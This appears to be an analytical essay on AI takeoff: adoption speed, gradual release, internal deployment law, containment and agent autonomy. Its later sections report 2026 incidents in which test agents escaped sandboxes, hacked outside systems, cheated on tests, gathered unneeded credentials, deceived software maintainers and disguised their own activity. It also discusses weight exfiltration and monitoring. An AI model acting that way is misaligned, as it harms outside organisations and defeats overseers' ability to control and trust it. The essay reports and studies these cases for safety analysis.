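*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI's economic impact can lag far behind its capability. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which has its own pace. Narayanan's slide presentation of the same name uses programming as an example. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Some individuals soon use the editor to make simple apps, but people and organisations take longer to change how they work.

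Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades longer in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators have good reason to move slowly. Test scores are a poor guide to when models will be put to use. A model may pass a professional exam without being able to do the job. Even if it is capable, a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it, train staff and decide who is responsible when it is wrong.

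After the release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to readers who thought a disappointing model supported the normal-technology view. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a breakthrough should not count against their view either. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

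They also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was impressively accurate about the technology but wrong about its effects on society, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This supports their claim that capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. It does not show that the effects will be slow, since a forecaster could also underestimate them.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argued in a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay that they had paid too little attention to recursive self-improvement. They answered that an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Alexander also disputed their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. He saw no reason to think that evolution had brought people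 close to the limit of these skills. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that AI can improve the tools and the training.

The prediction about persuasion matters beyond the economy because an AI system that could talk officials out of their rules would not have to wait for their approval. Christiano said in the November interview that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. If so, people would no longer control whether AI is adopted.

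*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, repeats many of Alexander's points with newer evidence and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence about whether adoption will be slow. A more serious problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test with news about AI models. They told the *AI 2027* team that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but Yudkowsky could accept the same prediction about the economy for any year before a catastrophe.

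### Could the effects arrive late and all at once?

AI adoption can start slowly and then speed up. Suppose a firm would have to spend £1 million reorganising its work around an AI system that then saved £100,000 a year. The firm declines because it would take ten years to recover the cost. A later system saves £400,000 a year and does most of the reorganising itself, which cuts the cost to £200,000. The firm would now recover its money in six months, twenty times as quickly, even though the annual savings are only four times as large. If many firms were in a similar position, they could all adopt AI within a year or two of each other.

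Progress in AI models could build up a large stock of unused ability. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that slower progress at the frontier would help the leading companies strategically by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that advancing models create. A pause would not necessarily reduce AI's economic effects in the short term, since customers could catch up with what existing models can already do.

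But some of the apparent overhang may not exist, because AI may not yet have the abilities that firms seem slow to adopt. As of late 2026, the best model succeeds on fewer than half of the freelance projects in one prominent test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete against figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

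Patel accepts much of this, even though he expects superintelligence soon. He has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, and he thinks it naive to believe GPT-6 can automate all office work. But if a single weakness keeps AI from doing many jobs, fixing it could make all of those jobs automatable at about the same time, so a missing ability does not always imply gradual change.

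The study by He and colleagues gives some support to both sides. After each of three major model releases, developers who used AI gained no more than colleagues who didn't, but their output rose with how much they had used it. This fits the idea that people need time to learn what a technology is good for. However, the comparison is imprecise, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and it would miss any benefit that reached everyone at once. On the other hand, when human reviewers became a bottleneck, the company got round it within months by letting AI review most of the code, which required no new law or outside permission.

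Adoption is therefore likely to be uneven. A sudden wave is most plausible in work that a firm can reorganise by itself, such as programming, bookkeeping or AI research. It is less plausible in medicine or aviation, unless governments change the rules or AI systems get round them. AI research matters most for takeoff speed, because AI companies can use a new model in their own work before they sell it.

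## Who gets to use the most capable systems, and when?

In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios, one project builds a powerful AI that no customer has ever used. In practice, developers have released most of their strongest models, often within months of building them, and more than a billion people now use AI. Since April 2026, however, some companies have again withheld dangerous abilities from the public. Companies also use new models in their own research before outsiders can try them.

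### From GPT-2 to a billion users

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news articles. The company published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and charged programmers to use it through an interface. Customers could send text and receive an answer, but they never held a copy of the model. A company that sells access this way can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the general public.

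Other developers let people download their models. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked its parameters online. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

This history is much closer to Christiano's gradual takeoff than to the early scenarios, since many people have used each generation of AI before the next one arrived. But companies might stop releasing their best models once those models can do most AI research.

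### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, argues that advanced AI should be introduced to society in stages. If a company deploys weaker systems first, it can see how they fail and correct them while mistakes still do fairly little harm. People learn what the technology is like, and governments have time to regulate it. OpenAI thought planning without this experience would be very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has only "one shot to get it right".

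Concrete systems also make it easier to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* makes this point about both the technical problem of alignment and political problems such as unemployment. OpenAI has kept to this approach, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which people learn from deployment as well as theory.

OpenAI also argues that wide access spreads power. Its *Built for broad benefit* calls a future with widely distributed power safer, partly because more people can then help society withstand harm from AI. But access to a company's products spreads power less if the company keeps much better systems for itself.

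Gradual release is best at finding faults that ordinary users trigger and can recognise. It is less useful against a system like the one in Cotra's scenario, which behaves well until it can take control. Lessons from weaker models help only if stronger ones fail in similar ways, which is less likely after a large jump in capability between releases. OpenAI itself expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly, even if it began slowly.

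Releasing products is also how OpenAI makes money, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from deployment fits the company's commercial strategy. This doesn't make the argument wrong. But when OpenAI said in 2023 that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, it did not specify what evidence would show this shift.

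### Would an early start leave less unused computing power?

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 statement, also said that many people at the company thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff. One reason was that starting early would leave less of a compute overhang, or unused computing power that could train a more capable model.

Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year. If developers train a larger model each year, each one can use twice as much computing power as the last. If they all stop for three years while chip production continues, the next model can use eight times as much. Society then has to deal with three years of growth in computing power at once.

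*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the argument in more detail. Its two authors did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument, but they wanted to state it as strongly as they could. They gave several reasons to think coordination would be easier early on. At the time, there were only a few leading companies, all Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it.

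An early start leaves less time before takeoff, so the argument also depends on time during takeoff being more valuable than time before it. The post gives reasons to think it is: researchers could study very powerful systems directly, governments usually regulate a technology after it appears, and people would be adapting to AI they were already using. It also suggests that researchers could use each generation of AI to help align the next, which would work best if no generation were far more capable than the one before.

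Readers of the post tried to quantify this trade-off. One guessed that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better hardware. If so, and if hardware kept improving during a six-month pause, developers could make up three months of the lost progress as soon as the pause ended. This would add six months before takeoff and remove three months during it, so the pause would help unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader thought a month during takeoff was worth ten beforehand for alignment research, in which case the pause would do more harm than good.

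A third calculation compares two possible worlds. In one, alignment is hard and technology makes takeoff fast whatever companies do, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% if they hold back and 0% if they accelerate. In the other, alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter a lot, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. A person would have to be about 98% sure of the first world to prefer holding back. But this result depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration makes survival ten times as likely in the second world, and the reader gave no evidence for that guess.

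The argument looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Chinese companies have joined the leading group, which makes coordination harder. Companies have also spent much of the revenue and investment their models attracted on chips, so early release helped create more computing power as well as using what already existed. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid much of the overhang. One reader thought chip production might be easier to restrain than software because it depends on a fragile supply chain across many countries.

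### Does release feed a race?

A company that releases a strong model shows its competitors what is possible and gives them a product to beat. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 statement that deployment could end up "accelerating an unsafe race". ChatGPT had already accelerated competition to some extent. Google had kept its chatbot technology mostly in-house, but announced a rival product about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

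*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* replies that holding a model back may achieve little if another company releases a similar one soon afterwards. The public would then see a larger jump in ability when the release came. This reply is stronger now that several companies have similar models than it was in 2022, when the first popular chatbot changed other companies' plans. But it doesn't account for sales, which pay for the next training run. Releasing a model can therefore speed up the race even if competitors learn nothing from it.

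### Restricted access returns

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

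Access to Claude Mythos Preview was restricted, but the project was not secret. Anthropic's competitors were among the users, and Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* identifies this as the first such document Anthropic had issued for a model it was not selling.

About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems check requests and pass them to a weaker model if they are about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or if someone seems to be using the answers to train a competing model. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered these safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

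The public release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had built a safeguard that blocked the researchers' method in more than 99% of cases.

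Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Supporters and critics of gradual release can both point to this episode. Outside researchers found a weakness quickly, and the company fixed it before anyone was known to have caused serious harm. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. But the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the weakness was, and millions of people lost access to Fable 5 while it decided. Anthropic has since promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

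By November, this split between public and restricted versions had become routine. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations, while the public can use Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards. Outside the restricted fields, the two perform similarly, with Mythos 5.2 scoring 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scoring 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks. The public can therefore use most of the system's general ability, including skills that help with AI research.

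### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company can restrict access to a dangerous ability only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it. The delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are still some months behind the strongest public models.

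Safeguards like Fable 5's work only while the company runs the model itself, so they can't protect an open-weight model that people have downloaded. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Users can't unlock a skill the model never learned, although they could try to train the model further to add it.

In a fast takeoff, open-weight models could end up far less capable than frontier models even if their lag in months never grew. If the frontier moves twice as fast and open-weight developers stay six months behind, they will be missing what used to be a year of progress. They could also fall further behind if companies stopped selling access to their best models, since competitors could no longer train on those models' answers. Comparisons of public models miss this part of the gap because they exclude unreleased systems.

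### The models the public doesn't see

Internal deployment means that a company uses an AI system itself, whether or not it later releases the system. This ranges from small tasks for the legal department to AI that runs large parts of the company's work with little supervision (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). It can last for months, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before release. A company could also keep a model internal permanently.

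Internal deployment matters for takeoff because a company can use a model for AI research without releasing it. The company could use its newest model to build a better one, use that to build another, and release none of them until much later. People outside the company would then judge the speed of progress from outdated products.

The growth model used earlier shows how much they could miss. Suppose *r* is 2, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and the company releases every model after a six-month delay. At the end of the first doubling, its internal software is twice as efficient as its public software. After five doublings, about 17 months in, the internal software is 32 times as efficient as it was at the start. The public model dates from month 11, when efficiency had risen only about 4.5-fold, so the internal software is now about seven times as efficient as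 the public version, although the delay is still six months.

Companies might also wait longer to release their models. Chips that serve customers can't run research experiments at the same time, a more capable model might need safeguards that take longer to build, and competitors can learn from a public model. But companies need revenue to buy more chips, and they would lose sales to competitors if they held back a much better model. Whether they keep releasing models quickly therefore depends partly on how much research the models can do compared with how much customers will pay for them.

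AI agents already do a substantial amount of the work inside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams stopped holding technical help sessions for researchers because agents now handled much of that work. People still chose the research priorities. These figures don't show whether the agents ran on unreleased models, but METR's work at Anthropic confirms that companies have such models.

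Internal deployment thus brings back part of the early scenarios, because outsiders might have no chance to test the systems that drive an internal takeoff. But the takeoff would not come from an unknown project, since the public knows which companies are building advanced AI and has used their earlier products.

### What the law requires for internal use

California and New York both regulate internal use to some extent. Their main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except for development or evaluation. A company must publish a report on a new model when it deploys it, so it doesn't have to publish one while only its own staff use the model.

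The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, has separate rules for internal use of AI models. A company must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The law does not define "extensively", so a company has considerable freedom to decide when internal use requires a review.

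New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the act's amendments as aligning it with California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A company that used a model only in California might therefore have no duties under the New York law until it released the model.

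The European Union's rules are broader in some ways but less certain to apply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

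| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use in the safety framework | Reviews before extensive use, and management of its risks | The same, described in detail | Covers models the company is developing or using |
| Regular reporting | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | A model report covers use of the model to develop other models |
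| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Can the public see it? | No | No | The AI Office must protect confidential information |

An earlier version of California's bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential. Confidentiality lets companies tell the state about sensitive problems without informing their competitors, but it also means independent researchers cannot check the assessments.

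Both state laws also require companies to report certain serious incidents, including some involving models that nobody outside the company has used. For example, a company must report that a model deceived it to escape monitoring if the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. California allows 15 days for such a report, and New York will allow 72 hours.

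Neither state's definition of an incident covers a sudden increase in research speed. Both define catastrophic risk by its possible results, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a model that evades control. A company could therefore double its research speed without having to report an incident, and would tell the state only if it considered the change relevant to one of those risks.

The EU code addresses the concern about takeoff more directly. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of serious risk, and Pistillo quotes a provision that requires companies to stop developing or using a model if its risks are unacceptable. Companies must also describe how they plan to improve a model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

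But it is still unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that a company never releases. The Act applies to AI systems a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union", which could include internal deployment in Europe but may leave out a model that only staff in California use. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, exempts some models used purely for internal processes but says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, still considers the position of general-purpose models uncertain.

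The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A model would probably not qualify if the company later sells it or also uses it to help its lawyers and accountants. A system built only to do AI research is more likely to qualify, even though it might speed up a takeoff more than any other.

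## Are capable systems kept off the internet?

Early accounts often assumed that developers would keep a dangerous AI system off the internet, at least at first. The turning point came when the developers connected it, by choice or because it tricked them, or when it broke out. In practice, developers began connecting language models to the web in 2021. They now sell agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can browse the web, run programs and spend money. In 2026 some agents acted against real organisations during tests, and developers began cutting some of the connections.

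The assumption was never universal. Yudkowsky's 2008 story begins with an AI that can already send email.

### The "leakproof" singularity

In 2010 David Chalmers described an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity". People would create AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could get out. They could watch it, perhaps through several rounds of self-improvement, and connect it to the real world only if it seemed safe.

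Chalmers thought perfect isolation was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets information out. If it can talk to its makers, it can tell them how many lives it would save if they gave it more access. Even without a conversation, a system far more intelligent than people could learn how its observers think from human writing, then adapt its behavior to them. People would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well, including hints in the design of the simulated world the AI inhabits. Chalmers concluded that if a superintelligence wants to escape, "it almost certainly will".

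He still thought isolation was worth trying with earlier and weaker systems, because people could study them for a while without giving them any control over the world. A simulated world also runs only as fast as the computer running it, which would slow an intelligence explosion. If the systems seemed safe, people could lower the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication.

Training a modern language model already breaks one of Chalmers's rules, because the training text contains a great deal of information about people.

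Bostrom had similar doubts in 2014, pointing out that a computer without a network connection might still send signals, for instance by using its own circuits as a radio transmitter. Tighter restrictions also make the system less useful, and its good behaviour in isolation proves little, since it may be pretending. In informal trials that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI in text conversations and persuaded several people to release it, but he never published the transcripts.

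Arguments about containing AI mostly concern systems much smarter than the people guarding them. The first models with internet access didn't have to outwit anyone to get it. Companies connected them because customers found them more useful that way.

### How models got online

In December 2021, OpenAI researchers described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links to answer questions. A language model on its own has no information about events after its training, and its answers often include made-up facts, so one that could look up facts and cite its sources seemed likely to be a much better product. The researchers thought the risk was low because the model could do little except search and read. But they warned that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that training might reward it for doing so.

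ChatGPT plugins followed in March 2023. They connected the chatbot to services such as the travel company Expedia and the grocery service Instacart, and OpenAI added a web browser and a tool for running code. Users could get current information and start a booking or an order without leaving the conversation, and the other companies gained a way to reach them.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could use a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Most office software has no special connection for a language model, and this ability might automate work without the need to build one for each program. The model completed only about 15% of the tasks on one standard test, compared with more than 70% for people. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce the ability while models were still fairly weak, which is the usual argument for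 gradual release. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, listed computer use as one of the model's main strengths.

During 2025, companies combined these abilities and added accounts and payment:

- In January, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and shop on websites but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. It saved customers time on routine errands, and at first OpenAI offered it only to subscribers paying $200 a month.
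- In February, Anthropic released Claude Code, which runs commands on a programmer's own computer. Programmers were already among the heaviest users of AI, and an agent that can run a program can also test and correct it.
- In July, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent put browsing and code execution together and could read a user's email if the user connected the account. Its customers could hand over a whole project, such as preparing for a meeting, instead of one question at a time.
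- In September, OpenAI let American users buy from some online sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows how hard it is to sell an isolated system. When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it had no internet access while it worked. Eighteen days later, OpenAI let customers turn access on, because programmers often need to download other people's software or test their own against an outside service.

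A company that kept its models offline while its competitors connected theirs would have lost customers, so there was no single moment when anyone had to decide whether to give AI access to the internet.

### What remains after the escape step

A system that is already online does not need to escape, as the one in Bostrom's story does. One of the better objections to the early scenarios was that sensible people would never connect such a machine to the internet, and that objection no longer applies. Developers also lose a natural point at which to stop and examine the system before it can affect the outside world.

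An AI system with internet access still depends on the company that operates it. When an agent uses a website, its model keeps running in a data centre, and the company can switch it off. To keep running after a shutdown, the system would have to copy its parameters somewhere else, pay for or steal the use of chips to run them on, and avoid being noticed.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and can be sent in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing data to a megabyte per second, sending it takes nearly 12 days, which gives staff much longer to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way, mainly to protect its models from theft. Running each copy also requires more than a terabyte of fast memory, which means a separate server with several expensive AI chips.

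An agent built on an open-weight model would not need to steal its parameters, which are already public, but it would still need hardware and money. For the strongest models, which run on machines that companies own or rent, copying the parameters has largely replaced escape as the most important step.

### Three incidents in 2026

Confinement can fail even when a developer intends it to hold. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave a restricted test environment. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model reached the internet, wrote to the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done. The test was evidence of the model's ability to escape but not of any inclination to, because it was following an instruction.

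OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, its models reached the internet without being asked to, from a test environment that was meant to be isolated. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The models compromised parts of the company's own research network and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

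The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and almost all of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the required answer by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that it would not count and carried on for days without improving their scores. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded some of the same behaviour, such as probing the limits of the test environment.

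The agents were supposed to work separately. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine, that METR counted 1,206 agents that communicated with one another and more than 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents declined to take part and called the attack unethical in their written reasoning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of problem that month, after deliberately giving agents internet access and switching off some safeguards to measure the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, nine of them involving Claude Mythos 5, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI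 has found no evidence of real-world harm.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases involving real websites, some of them run by American federal, state or local agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to get data that normally required payment. These cases resemble what the WebGPT researchers warned about in 2021. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and briefed the White House.

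### How quickly did people notice?

AISI's security team received an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI acknowledged that in several cases, success or failure had depended on little except human vigilance.

OpenAI was much slower. An agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity within days. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious it was, so they repaired the damage and let testing resume. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and almost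 eight weeks after the first unintended connection.

OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It already used such monitors elsewhere but had not applied them to this test. The calculation may overstate the monitors' effectiveness, since OpenAI had improved them after studying what went wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation can't determine how well the company responded, because that period leaves out the warnings in May and the discovery.

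Anthropic took longer still to find one of four cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records and published them on 30 July. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and came to light only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A larger search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

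| Incident | Did the developer or tester intend internet access? | What stopped it or brought it to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | A security alert at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in | Compromised systems and some private data |
| Anthropic's security tests | No | Searches of old records | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
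| AISI's test | Yes | A security alert, and a maintainer who refused the code | None found |
| Anthropic's October cases | Yes, with limits | The company's own investigation | Minimal, in Anthropic's judgement |

### A partial return to isolation

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. It is building more isolated test environments and now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they train or take tests with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

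Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). AISI no longer treats internet access as the default and asks for a reason each time. Neither company has stopped developing more capable models, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both have paused or slowed some training and releases.

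These restrictions apply to research and testing. Customers' agents are still online, so a model may now have less internet access during testing than after release. This is somewhat reasonable, because products have more safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

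But a test without the internet reveals less about what a model will do when it has access. A realistic imitation creates another problem, because a model that has often used a simulated internet has some reason to expect another one. In several of the incidents, the models reasoned that their targets were part of a simulation, even after finding evidence that the targets were real.

Mistaking reality for a test doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed AISI's test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. Anthropic also edited a record of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the target was real, and the model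 still attacked.

### How much does this support the early scenarios?

The early writers were right that isolation would be hard to maintain. It failed at OpenAI, a leading developer, with models well short of superintelligence, and the agents did not need to persuade anyone to let them out. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blames the people who lowered the safeguards and kept going after the first warnings. His criticism is fair, but it gives little reason to expect that future systems will stay contained, since the early scenarios also depend on people making mistakes.

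The AI in Bostrom's story leaves confinement to pursue its own long-term aims, whereas these agents were trying to complete tasks that people had given them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that current models aim to gain power. But a model can do serious damage without that aim if it persists at a difficult task and gives too little weight to the limits on how it may complete it. Some of OpenAI's agents did, however, begin to collect passwords and access that their tasks didn't require but that might be useful later.

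No takeover followed, and OpenAI mentions no attempt by the agents to copy their own parameters or resist being shut down. Once staff understood what was happening, they could end it by stopping the runs, because the models were still on computers the company controlled. The agents also left a detailed written record of their plans, which made the investigation much easier. In its own four cases, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal what it did. In AISI's test, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent when someone publicly challenged the harmful code.

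## How long can AI systems work without human direction?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 kept working for days without human direction. Early writers disagreed about whether people would build such systems. By late 2026 the best models could finish some well-defined software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. These models are much less dependable on ordinary work.

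### Would advanced AI be a tool or an agent?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent. He described both as calculating which action would most increase some quantity, but a tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, which the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he thought that even AGI could run as a tool. He thought such an AGI would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would not be trying to bring anything about, and that this should be "our default picture of how AGI will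 work".

According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would be hard to build and that developers would not obviously choose to build AGI that way. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions), the writer Gwern Branwen went further and argued that competition would push tools into becoming agents. If a person's approval takes half the time of every trade, a trading firm can at most double its speed by improving its algorithm. Removing the person lets it go much faster. People also become worse at checking a system as it improves. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

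Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that acts can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. An agent that has learned when acting doesn't help can always match a tool by only answering.

At first, developers built something close to Karnofsky's tools. GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT had gained most of their ability by predicting text and could do little except answer questions. Companies then trained such models to carry out tasks and sold them as agents, largely for the reason Branwen gave. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, likewise attributes the change to what customers want. That demand also worked against Drexler's hope that AI would remain a collection of limited services.

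Karnofsky was therefore wrong about the default, but his distinction between tools and agents still exists as a setting. The same coding model is a tool when it proposes a command and waits for approval, and an agent when it runs the command straight away.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how much AI can do alone is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successes after one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

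METR next fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

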